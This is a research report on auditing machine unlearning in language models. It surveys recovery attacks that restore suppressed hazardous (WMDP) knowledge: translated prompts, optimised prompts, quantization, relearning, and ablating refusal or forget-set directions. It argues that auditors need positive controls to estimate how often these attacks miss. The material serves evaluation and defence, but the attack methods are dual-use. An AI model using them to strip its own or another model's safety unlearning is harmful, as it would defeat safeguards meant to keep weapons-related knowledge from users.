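# Measuring how often recovery attacks miss retained knowledge, using positive-control models

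## What does a failed recovery attack tell an auditor?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. The forget set is the facts or texts to be removed. Interest in unlearning grew from around 2016 in response to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand that companies delete their personal data, and nobody had an efficient way to delete data from a model that had already learned from it. Researchers have since proposed unlearning for copyrighted books and for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

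Practical unlearning methods alter the weights of an existing model because training a new one without the forget set is computationally infeasible in most cases, according to Lizzo and Heck's survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026). Some methods train the model to increase its error on the forget set. Others disrupt the internal activations that the unwanted material triggers.

Such changes can either remove the knowledge from the weights or suppress it, which leaves it there but stops the model from using it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, treat removal and suppression as separate goals that need separate techniques and may count differently in law. They also point out that nobody can find and delete one piece of information in a model's parameters the way one deletes a row from a database.

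Removal and suppression can look identical from outside, because in both cases the model fails to answer. An early example is a version of Llama-2 that two researchers trained to forget Harry Potter. It scored 77% below the original on their measure of how well the model continued Potter-related text. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, then gave it trivia questions about the books, and it did about as well as the original.

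Auditors test unlearned models with recovery attacks. A recovery attack is any procedure that tries to make an unlearned model show the knowledge it was meant to lose. If the attack recovers nothing above a threshold set beforehand, the auditor has a null result and must decide how strongly it suggests that the knowledge is gone.

### A common test, and the main attacks

Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It is called a proxy because the questions cover precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing them does not itself give anyone that knowledge. The first version had 4,157 questions; the current one has 3,668, including 1,273 on biology, according to *ICCU* (2026). Li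 and colleagues also published an unlearning method that lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing scores 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

Attackers have several ways to try to get that score back.

The simplest recovery attack is to rephrase the question, translate it, or put a few solved examples before it (few-shot prompting). In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that an unlearned Llama-3 model answered 3% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, far below guessing because it mostly gave no usable answer. When the same questions were translated into Hindi, it answered 37% correctly. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) found the same problem in a more recent model, which scored a near-perfect 0.999 on a standard forgetting metric but still leaked in 74.7%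 of attempts with reworded prompts. The paper counted a response as a leak if a judge model scored it above 0.2 out of 1.

A program, rather than a person, searches for optimised prompts. It uses the model's gradients to swap tokens in the prompt repeatedly until the output moves towards the wanted answer.

Other attacks read or edit the model's internals. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the hidden activations, and the related logit lens applies the model's output layer to its intermediate layers. An attacker can also remove the direction along which the unlearned model's activations differ from the original's (orthogonalization), or delete the few weights that seem to suppress the knowledge.

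Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, usually to save memory. It works as an attack because unlearning often changes each weight only slightly. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) explains that the old and new values then round to the same number, and much of the forgotten knowledge comes back.

Relearning attacks train the unlearned model further, on part of the forget set or on other data. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), training briefly on unrelated general-knowledge questions raised one model's score on the forgotten facts from 15% to 58%.

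Recovery attacks differ widely in how much knowledge they recover. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran several of them on the same copy of Zephyr-7B, unlearned with a method called RMU. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology and the unlearned one 29.9%. The unlearned model's score was 31.8% with the logit lens, 53.9% with an optimised prompt, 62.4% after fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set, and 64.7% with orthogonalization, which recovered all of the lost accuracy. An auditor who used only the logit lens would have reported a null result, even though the model had retained nearly all of the knowledge.

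An attack's strength also varies from one model to the next. On a copy of Zephyr-7B unlearned by another method, NPO, the logit lens did somewhat better (38.6%) and orthogonalization much worse (45.1%). Łucki and colleagues undid most of RMU's effect with ten training examples from outside the forget set, whereas in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuning on irrelevant samples failed to restore the knowledge, although a small number of relevant samples restored it fully. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that padding the question with Hindi filler text raised accuracy to 57.3% on a model unlearned with ELM, and that the success of such prompts depended on the unlearning method.

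### Two explanations of a null result

A failed recovery attack may mean that the knowledge is gone or that the attack was too weak to find it. An auditor can't tell which from the audited model alone, because the result looks the same either way. Li and colleagues faced this problem when they trained linear probes on their unlearned models and the probes did barely better than chance. They concluded that their method did more than hide the information superficially. Łucki and colleagues also failed to read the answers from the activations when they applied the logit lens to models unlearned with RMU, another method from Li's team. They then recovered the knowledge by other means, which showed that the logit lens had missed knowledge the models retained.

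Researchers in other sciences deal with this by running the test on samples whose status they already know. In an unlearning audit, a positive control is a model known to retain the knowledge, and a negative control is a model known to lack it. The auditor attacks both in the same way as the audited model. The attack can succeed or fail on each kind of control, so the auditor counts four outcomes.

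| | Attack reports recovery | Attack reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Model retains the knowledge** (positive control) | Correct detection. The share of positive controls that land here is the detection power. | Miss. The share that land here is the false-negative rate, which equals one minus the detection power. |
| **Model lacks the knowledge** (negative control) | False alarm. The share of negative controls that land here is the false-positive rate. | Correct null. |

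Detection power is the probability that the procedure reports recovery when the knowledge is present. False alarms also occur. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a relearning attack raised one model's score partly by repairing general damage. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that some optimised prompts may raise only multiple-choice accuracy.

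An invented example shows how much the top row of the table matters. Two auditors test the same unlearned model with different attacks, and neither recovers anything. Each has also run their attack on 20 positive controls. Auditor A's attack found the knowledge in 19 of them and auditor B's in 4, so the estimated detection power is 95% for A and 20% for B, with wide confidence limits because there were only 20 controls. If the audited model still holds the knowledge, A's attack had a 5% chance of missing it and B's had an 80% chance.

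Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about the model. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the model retains the knowledge, *d* the detection power and *f* the false-positive rate. After a null result the probability of retention is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose both auditors start with a 50% probability that the model retains the knowledge, and neither attack ever raises a false alarm. After a failed attack, A's probability falls to 0.025/0.525, or about 5%. B's falls only to 0.40/0.90, or about 44%, so a full audit has left her estimate roughly where it started.

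A 50% starting probability that the knowledge is retained may be too low, since suppression has often been mistaken for removal. If the starting probability is 90%, A's null result lowers it to 31% and B's lowers it to 88%. Even a strong attack's failure does not prove removal, but readers of A's report can work out how much to lower their estimate because it includes the positive-control result of 19 out of 20. Without that figure, they could not tell the two null results apart.

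### Weak attacks have misled before

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) makes the clearest argument on this point, in a study of membership inference, a privacy attack that guesses whether an example was in a model's training data. Unlearning researchers often use this attack as a test. The unlearning passes if the attacker can no longer tell a forgotten example from one the model never saw.

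Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set. They then made 40 versions of each classifier, applying unlearning to 200 pictures from a single class in each version. They compared two attacks on these models. The weaker one, the best of the common type they tried, applies the same decision rule to every picture. The stronger one, U-LiRA, builds a separate rule for each picture using 128 models that learned and then unlearned it and 128 that never saw it. It fits a bell curve to each group's confidence in the correct label, then checks which curve better matches the model under attack.

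Without unlearning, both attacks were right more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After either of the two best unlearning methods, the weaker attack dropped below 60%, so an auditor using it would have reported that unlearning had nearly succeeded. U-LiRA, the stronger attack, stayed above 70% on the same models. The gap appeared again when the team fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 300 handmade examples and then tried to unlearn them. The team concluded that when an attack is far from the best possible one, its failure is weak evidence that the unlearning worked.

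The two attacks looked equally good before unlearning, so anyone who checked them only on untouched models would have had no warning that one would fail afterward.

These numbers are limited evidence about knowledge, though. Membership inference looks for traces of training, but excessive unlearning leaves traces too. Hayes and colleagues found that some examples became easy to spot because the model's error on them had grown abnormally large. U-LiRA can succeed on such an example even though the model could never reproduce it. Knowledge audits can use the reasoning about weak attacks, but not the percentages. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning in *SMI*. The usual membership attack learns to separate training examples from unseen ones, but unlearned examples sit in a different region of the model's feature space from unseen examples. Sun and colleagues derive a bound on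 the attack's error that grows with this mismatch, and they warn that auditors can mistake a failure of the attack for forgetting.

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, describe a case closer to recovered knowledge. They tried existing fine-tuning attacks on image classifiers that had unlearned a whole class of pictures. The attacks mostly failed to bring the class back, and where one succeeded, it badly damaged the rest of the model. Yet a plot of the internal features showed that pictures of the forgotten class still formed a tight cluster, so the network could tell them apart from everything else and had lost only the label.

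So they built an attack for that structure. The attacker runs five pictures of the forgotten class through the network, averages their features just before the final layer to get a "prototype", and blends it into the final layer as the weights for the missing class. The attacker chooses the blend so that accuracy on the other classes drops by no more than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised accuracy on the forgotten class from 0% to 99.98% for a classifier treated with a method called Boundary Expand, and from 0% to 95.34% for one treated with SalUn.

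These figures need a negative control, and Ha and colleagues ran one. A classifier retrained from scratch without the class, so with no knowledge of it to recover, scored 58.70% under the same attack. Features learned from the other nine classes, plus five sample pictures, were evidently enough to reach that score. A score such as the 64.08% from a classifier unlearned with random labels is therefore hard to interpret as recovery. The results for Boundary Expand and SalUn are so far above 58.70% that those classifiers must have kept some knowledge of the class. For models like these, a null result from fine-tuning would have been a false negative.

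### What makes a model a valid positive control

Everything above assumes that something other than the attack under test has shown that the positive-control models retain the knowledge. Otherwise the measurement is circular. If an auditor uses only the models on which her attack succeeded as positive controls and runs the attack again, she will find a detection power of 100%, even if the attack often misses retained knowledge in other models.

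Independent evidence can come from a model's behaviour, as when it answers the questions correctly without an attack, or from its training record. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) trained 30 models on a set of facts about fictitious authors and 30 on similar data without those facts, so it had the right answer for every model before measuring anything. It used the two pools to test forgetting metrics rather than attacks. Given one random model from each pool, a common metric based on word overlap would rank the model trained on the facts higher only 79% of the time. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied the same design to 20 metrics. In the related field of benchmark contamination, which concerns models that have trained on their own test questions, *CleanScore* (2026) deliberately leaked 100 test items into a model's training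 and then ran its usual audit to see how much the audit would miss.

Evidence that a model retains knowledge can also come from a different attack than the one being tested, provided that attack cannot add the knowledge itself. Orthogonalization on the RMU model qualifies fairly well, since it changes activations and trains nothing, so the 64.7% must reflect something already in the weights. The model is therefore a usable positive control for the logit lens, which failed to recover the knowledge, but not for orthogonalization itself. It is also a doubtful control for attacks closely related to orthogonalization, because attacks that exploit the same weakness tend to succeed on the same models, and the measured power would be too high.

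The auditor must also run the same attack on the controls and the audited model, with the same number of attempts, training steps, scoring rule and threshold for calling something a recovery. If the auditor spends a week tuning prompts on the controls and an afternoon on the audited model, the detection power measured on the controls applies only to the week-long attack.

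## What does attacking the original checkpoint establish?

The original checkpoint, the model before unlearning, is the easiest positive control to justify because its correct answers without any attack show that it holds the knowledge. The auditor runs the same full attack on it as on the unlearned model. If the original checkpoint then fails to answer correctly, the attack is faulty, and a null result from the unlearned model is uninformative until the auditor fixes the attack.

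The auditor should also run the same search over attack settings on both the original and the unlearned model, and pick the best setting for each. Attacks that train a model depend heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, so attackers usually try several rates and keep the best. The rate that works best on the original may have no effect on the unlearned model, or may ruin it.

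### Faults that show up on the original

A recovery attack with too high a learning rate destroys a model's knowledge along with whatever was suppressing it. The unlearned model then scores low both before and after the attack, which looks like successful removal. If the auditor runs the same attack on the original checkpoint, the score drops from high to low, so she can see that the attack destroyed the knowledge.

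Scores also depend on the format of the question. In 2024, Doshi and Stickland tested an unlearned Llama-3 that gave no usable answer to most WMDP biology questions. They found that five solved examples or a simple rewording could raise accuracy more than tenfold. An auditor who sees only a very low score can't tell whether unlearning broke the model's ability to answer in that format or any model would fail in that format. She can find out by giving the original checkpoint the same prompt.

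A low score on the original checkpoint may also come from a broken grader. For example, if the attack trains a model to write its answer out in full but the scoring program accepts only a letter from A to D, the program will mark every right answer wrong, for both models. An auditor who sees a low score on the original should read the answers, where a mistake like this is easy to spot.

Finally, the model never knew the answers to some questions. Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on WMDP biology before Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method. If it knew some of the answers and guessed evenly among the four options on the rest, it knew about 54% of them (calculated here, not by Li and colleagues). No attack can recover the other 46%. The auditor could keep only the questions that the original model gets right, but on the same assumption, about one in six of those answers would be lucky guesses.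 Asking each question twice, with the options shuffled, and keeping only those the model gets right both times would cut that share to about one in twenty.

### The retraining test

Deeb and Roger built this control into their measure of unlearning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (October 2024). At the time, it was still unclear whether the leading methods removed knowledge or only made it harder to reach.

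They started from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but imagine training the same model in a world where it was 1949. If unlearning has really removed the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. Let *Y* be the answer, *θ* the weights after training and *U* the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete when

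*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate that quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a relearning attack. They collected facts that do not help in guessing one another, unlearned all of them, and split them at random into two sets, T and V. The attacker trains the unlearned model on T and then tests it on V. Training on T may undo the suppression of V, because the unlearning covered both sets, but it should not teach the model anything about V, because the facts are independent. High accuracy on V therefore means that the answers were still in the weights. Accuracy near chance means that the mutual information is "probably low", as they put it, and how probable that is depends on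 how good the attack is.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. T had 628 facts and V had 157, and the team ran the attack twice with different choices of V. Three of the datasets contained facts that the model had learned in pretraining, its main training on a huge body of text:

- *Years* paired events of the twentieth century with their dates.
- A second set came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Its subjects fell into ten broad categories, with four going into T, one into V and the other five serving as knowledge the model should keep.
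- *WMDP-Deduped* was a thinned version of the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. Many of the originals overlap, and some are near copies of each other, so a model trained on one could answer another. An aggressive filter cut 3,260 questions to 785.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forget set while doing well on other text, by minimising −*L*<sub>forget</sub> + *α L*<sub>retain</sub>, where each *L* is the model's error on that material and *α* sets the balance. RMU disturbs the activations in some layers when the prompt is about the unwanted subject, while limiting changes to them on other prompts. The third method, random incorrect answers, trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell by no more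 than 5% of its original value. They applied unlearning to facts written as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for the attack and the scoring, because unlearning should remove the fact itself and not just one way of writing it.

The attack included a search over six learning rates, the highest 32 times the lowest. At each rate, the model went through T six times, with a test on V after each pass. Only the best of the 36 results counted, which inflates any model's score. A model that only guessed would average 25% on 157 four-choice questions, but the best of 36 independent results would average about 32% (calculated here; results from the same training run are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller). Running the same search on the original checkpoint gives it a similar boost, which makes the comparison fairer.

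RMU and gradient difference both lowered accuracy on the forget set considerably, and random incorrect answers lowered it less. After retraining on T, accuracy on V came back close to its original level on all three datasets. To put a number on this, Deeb and Roger defined

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after the attack) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the attack).

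The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on the pretrained facts, but it fell below 35% for two of the three methods on invented birthdays that had been trained into the model before unlearning. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. On the *Years* data, RMU was strengthened until accuracy on the knowledge to be kept had fallen to 25%, and retraining still brought back high accuracy on the forgotten facts. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

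Later methods have had similar trouble with pretrained knowledge, as in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026).

### Why the original has to go through the attack as well

The paper's abstract describes the 88% more loosely, as a share of "pre-unlearning accuracy". Whether to divide by the original model's score before or after the attack matters whenever the attack changes that score. Suppose the attack's training lowers the original's score from 70% to 60%, and the unlearned model scores 57% after the same attack. Dividing by 70% gives a recovery of 81%, which makes it look as if unlearning removed about a fifth of the knowledge. The recovery is 95% if we divide by 60%, which is fairer because the attack lowers the score by ten points even without unlearning. Training can also raise the original's score, for instance by giving it practice with multiple-choice questions, and dividing by the score before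 the attack would then overstate the recovery.

The recovery rate is above zero even for a model that knows nothing. Such a model will score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 36% if the original scores 70% after the attack. Subtracting 25 points from both scores before dividing removes this floor. With the original at 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would then become 81%, which is still most of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger put the sampling error at no more than 5.5 points either way for each accuracy, so small differences between recovery rates don't mean much.

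The comparison with the original model was especially useful for testing RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material to make that material harder to recover through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger got a treated model from the method's developers, split its data into parts with little overlap, and tried more learning rates and training lengths than they had for the other methods. They then tried the same settings on the untreated model. Their best accuracy on the treated model was as high as their best on the untreated one.

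Without the untreated model, the researchers could not have known when to stop searching. A middling score could have been the highest that any training on T would produce, or they might not yet have found the right learning rate. An auditor who stopped after a few settings might have reported a null result for RepNoise, even if those settings worked well on the untreated model.

### An attack that does nothing would pass

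The main weakness of this control is that it can't expose an attack too weak to undo suppression, because nothing in the original checkpoint has been suppressed. If the learning rate is set to zero, for example, the attack changes no weights, but the original will still answer its questions and the auditor will record a success. The control does expose procedures that damage knowledge or fail to register it, so a success shows that the attack can detect knowledge that hasn't been suppressed.

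The weaker membership inference attack that Hayes and colleagues tried had a weakness that showed only after unlearning. Deeb and Roger would expect their own attack to fail if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, such as a different layer. Training on T might then expose the facts in T but leave those in V hidden, even though the same attack would look flawless on the original checkpoint.

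The auditor also has to judge detection in both models by the score after the attack, not by how far the attack raised it. Many papers report the gain, but if a large gain is what counts as recovery, the original can never qualify, because its score was high to begin with. If it scores 65% before and after the attack, the gain is zero, and the measured detection power is 0% however good the attack is. She might, for example, report recovery if a model's score after the attack is more than halfway between the score from guessing and the attacked original's score. The original then passes more or less automatically, which is another sign that its success proves little.

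The original is also only one model, so running the attack on it twenty times with different random seeds shows how much the attack varies from run to run, but not how it would perform on twenty different models. Success in all twenty runs is therefore much weaker evidence than success on twenty separate models in which knowledge is hidden in different ways. Using that result in Bayes' rule as a detection power of 100% would be a mistake.

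If the attack fails on the original checkpoint, the audit has to stop. Success rules out some basic errors with little effort, but the auditor still needs other controls to estimate the false-negative rate.

### Getting hold of the checkpoint

Academic researchers rarely have to ask for an original checkpoint, because they mostly unlearn open models that anyone can download. Only the developer can supply the original checkpoint of a closed model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. But OpenAI said in a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates.

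Evaluators gained deeper access to models in 2026, though mostly for other purposes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit evaluator use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In June, OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, so METR could prompt the models but did not hold the weights (METR, 2026). Prompts are enough for some recovery attacks, but relearning attacks also require training the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning among the kinds of access that assessors may need. It also notes that some evaluators have received "helpful-only" models, which have weaker safety training. Such a model can't substitute for the original if the developer made it from the unlearned model, because it would have been through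 the same unlearning.

The arrangements announced in the autumn come closer to giving evaluators the original checkpoint. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) let assessors receive model checkpoints when an evaluation needs them. Apollo Research gets selected training checkpoints, and METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These terms could cover a model from before unlearning.

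None of these projects is about unlearning, however. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months on whether models try to subvert human control, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Access is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An unlearning auditor under similar terms might be allowed to attack the original checkpoint but not to publish the resulting score.

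If the original checkpoint is missing, no number of queries to the unlearned model will show an auditor how the attack would have done on the original. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found in simulated audits that extra queries or computing power can sometimes replace deeper access to a model. But they varied how much an auditor could see of the model under audit, and the original checkpoint is a second model.

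A developer may have good reason to refuse to share the original checkpoint, since it still holds the knowledge the developer wanted to remove. The auditor could then work on the developer's premises, or write the full attack and watch the developer's staff run it on the original. In either case she needs evidence, such as training records, that the developer made the unlearned model from this checkpoint. If she were given an earlier checkpoint with less of this knowledge, she would discard every question it failed, and the audit would never test the unlearned model on those questions.

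## Can partly unlearned models serve as positive controls?

A partly unlearned model has gone through unlearning but still holds some of the knowledge. It matches the audited model more closely than the original checkpoint does, because the attack has to get past whatever stops the model from answering. An attack with its learning rate set to zero correctly fails on a partly unlearned model but passes on the original checkpoint.

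It is hard to show that a partly unlearned model still retains the knowledge, because it may answer hardly any of the questions. The auditor needs other evidence, and the control is only as reliable as that evidence.

### Where partly unlearned models come from

Published research is the easiest source of positive controls. Many teams release the models they have unlearned, and other teams then attack them, so an auditor can pick models from which an attack other than the one being tested has already recovered knowledge.

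*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* found that models unlearned with RMU held up well against a range of prompts. But Łucki and colleagues had already used orthogonalization to recover all of an RMU model's lost accuracy. If the RMU models in the later study also kept their knowledge, the prompts missed it, and the result is better evidence of the prompts' limits than of RMU's effectiveness.

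*Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* reports the probability that three unlearned models gave to the correct answers in the forget set. This probability was 0.992 in the full model and between 0.03 and 0.09 after unlearning, where anything below 0.104 counted as successful forgetting. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits left all three models under that threshold, but quantizing them to 4 bits raised the probability to 0.21 in one model and to about 0.65 and 0.67 in the others. The knowledge was evidently still there, so the 8-bit test had missed it in all three models.

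The auditor can also make her own controls. She applies the developer's unlearning method to the original checkpoint and saves copies at increasing strengths of unlearning. To vary the strength, she can change a setting, such as the weight on the material the model should keep, or stop the training early. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, varied such settings for three methods to see how much general ability models lost under each one as they forgot more. Their unlearning runs lasted 125 steps, so saving a copy every 25 steps would give an auditor five models.

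A graded series matches the audited model well because it can share the same original model, unlearning method and forget set. It also shows the unlearning strength at which an attack stops working, and the auditor can fit a curve to the results. But both the amount of knowledge that remains and how well the unlearning hides it change along the series. At the weak end, the model still answers many questions unaided, so it has clearly kept some knowledge. If the attack fails at the strong end, the auditor again can't tell whether the knowledge is gone or the attack was too weak.

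### Three attacks on six checkpoints

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a participant in a BlueDot Impact project programme reported applying three recovery attacks to six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned on the WMDP biology material by a different method. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions, and the unlearned versions scored between 26% and 35%.

The methods RMU, NPO and gradient difference (GradDiff) appeared earlier. IDK-AP trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. The other two, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, add a term meant to make the unlearning survive later fine-tuning.

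The first attack tested whether the models were simply refusing to answer. Earlier research had traced refusals in chat models to a single direction in the activations. The author estimated this direction from harmful requests, removed it, and checked that refusals stopped on new requests.

The second attack was orthogonalization, which here removed a direction calculated from forget-set prompts. It comes from *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, in which Arditi and Chughtai noticed that activations in an RMU model suddenly grow much larger at layer 8. They suggested that when the subject is hazardous, RMU adds a large random vector that drowns out everything else, and that removing the vector might reverse this effect.

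The third attack fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems with no biology in it.

The table gives the share of lost biology accuracy that each attack restored. The author reported the shares for the forget-set direction. The fine-tuning shares are calculated here in the same way, by dividing the gain by the gap between the unlearned score and 73.2%.

| Checkpoint | Score before attack | Refusal direction removed | Forget-set direction removed | Fine-tuned on GSM8K |
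|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28% | No clean direction found | 57% | 92% |
| ILU-RMU | 34% | No recovery | 61% | 61% |
| NPO | 27% | Model too incoherent to test | 64% | 48% |
| IDK-AP | 35% | No refusals to remove | 19% | 14% |
| GradDiff | 26% | Model too incoherent to test | None confirmed | 59% |
| NPO-ILU | 27% | Model too incoherent to test | None confirmed | 37% |

ILU-RMU is the most relevant case for an auditor. Removing the refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, so the intervention worked as intended, but the biology score did not improve. The 95% confidence interval excluded any gain above 1.4 percentage points, which is less than 4% of the lost accuracy (calculated here). Removing matched and random directions for comparison had no effect either.

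An auditor who ran only this attack would have found a very precise null result. Yet the other two attacks each restored about 60% of the lost accuracy on the same checkpoint. Neither could have taught the model biology, since one involves no training and the other trains on arithmetic, so the model had retained knowledge that this attack missed.

The narrow interval was correct, but only as an estimate of how much this attack changed the score. Testing on ten times as many questions would have narrowed it further without making the attack better at finding knowledge that refusal wasn't hiding.

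The same kind of attack can succeed when refusal is the obstacle. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* describes an attack on a version of Llama-2-7B treated with LUNAR, a method that makes the model refuse forget-set questions. The difference in activations between refused and answered prompts was by far the largest at layer 22, the layer LUNAR had modified. Removing the direction of that difference at half strength restored about 45% of the answers. The measured power of a refusal attack will therefore depend heavily on how many of the controls retain knowledge but refuse to answer.

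Fine-tuning on GSM8K also recovers accuracy inconsistently. It restored 92% of the lost accuracy in the RMU checkpoint above, but Fan and colleagues tried it on an RMU version of Qwen2.5-14B and the score stayed at 32%. Training the same model on the forget set raised the score to 79%, though some of that gain may come from newly taught knowledge.

The six-checkpoint comparison reports doubts about several of its gains. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so its higher multiple-choice score may not reflect knowledge, and the same goes for NPO-ILU. Fine-tuning raised GradDiff's general knowledge score from 25% to 55%, so much of its gain in biology may reflect a broken model starting to work again.

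The author also read the RMU and ILU-RMU models' reasoning in cases where removing the forget-set direction had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning supported the new answer in only 40% of the RMU cases and 47% of the ILU-RMU cases. In the rest, it contradicted the answer, was incoherent, or gave no support. Some of these failures came from the checkpoints rather than the attack. Even when the answer had been right all along, the reasoning was contradictory in 37% of RMU cases and 30% of ILU-RMU cases, compared with about 7% for the original model. The samples were small.

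Even so, the null result for ILU-RMU does not hold. If only 47% of the regained points count, removing the forget-set direction still recovered about 11 percentage points (this report's rough calculation), eight times the largest gain consistent with the refusal result.

### Unchanged, suppressed and collapsed models

GradDiff shows why an auditor has to screen candidate models before using them as positive controls. An attack can fail on a model because unlearning has badly damaged it, and an attack on a model that unlearning barely changed will also show no gain.

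Ataee and Triantafillou propose a way to tell such models apart in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026). For each weight *i* they calculate

*F<sub>i</sub>* = average over texts of (∂*L*/∂*θ<sub>i</sub>*)²,

where *L* is the model's error on a text and *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the weight. A large value means that a small change to the weight would alter the error a good deal. They compare the whole pattern of values before and after unlearning on three kinds of text: the forget set, related material that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia.

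They class the unlearning as having had no effect if the pattern shifts by less than 1.5% on every kind of text. They class it as destructive if the shift on general text is more than 1% and at least three-quarters of the shift on the forget set or the related material, whichever is larger. In the remaining models, the change is concentrated around the subject, so these are the candidates for suppression.

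They then ran the same relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, training each one five times through 50 documents from the forget set. The original model scored 69.8% on WMDP biology and 65.7% on general knowledge. These are some of the results:

| Kind of model | Method | Biology, before → after attack | General knowledge, before → after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | RSV | 70.5% → 70.5% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
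| Suppressed | DPO | 64.1% → 69.8% | 64.1% → 65.7% |
| Suppressed | NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| Suppressed | RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Suppressed | Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.8% → 28.7% |
| Collapsed | LoKU+FILA | 23.4% → 24.8% | 25.3% → 25.9% |

The gain is close to zero for both the unchanged and the collapsed models. RSV had no lost knowledge to recover. The collapsed models could barely answer questions on any subject, so their low biology scores are not evidence that biology knowledge was selectively removed. An auditor who counted either kind of model as a positive control and looked only at the gain would record misses that have little to do with suppression.

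After the attack, the suppressed models scored within about a point of the original, although their scores beforehand ranged from 27% to 64%. The drop in a model's score is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge it retains.

Collapsed models should not be used as negative controls either, because a broken model may still hold the knowledge. SPUL, another method that Ataee and Triantafillou class as destructive, freezes the model's weights in its last phase and trains only 20 artificial tokens placed before the prompt. With these tokens, the model scored 24.7% on biology and 23.9% on general knowledge. Since the last phase leaves the weights unchanged, deleting the tokens should restore a working model that still has its biology knowledge.

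The labels don't always predict an attack's effect, either. A version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with gradient ascent was labeled destroyed, yet it regained 16.5 percentage points under the same attack, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. The same method can also affect models quite differently. RMU lowered Zephyr's biology score from 64.5% to 27.4% but left Qwen3-32B at 83.0%, slightly above its original 81.5%, so an auditor can't assume that every model treated with RMU is suppressed.

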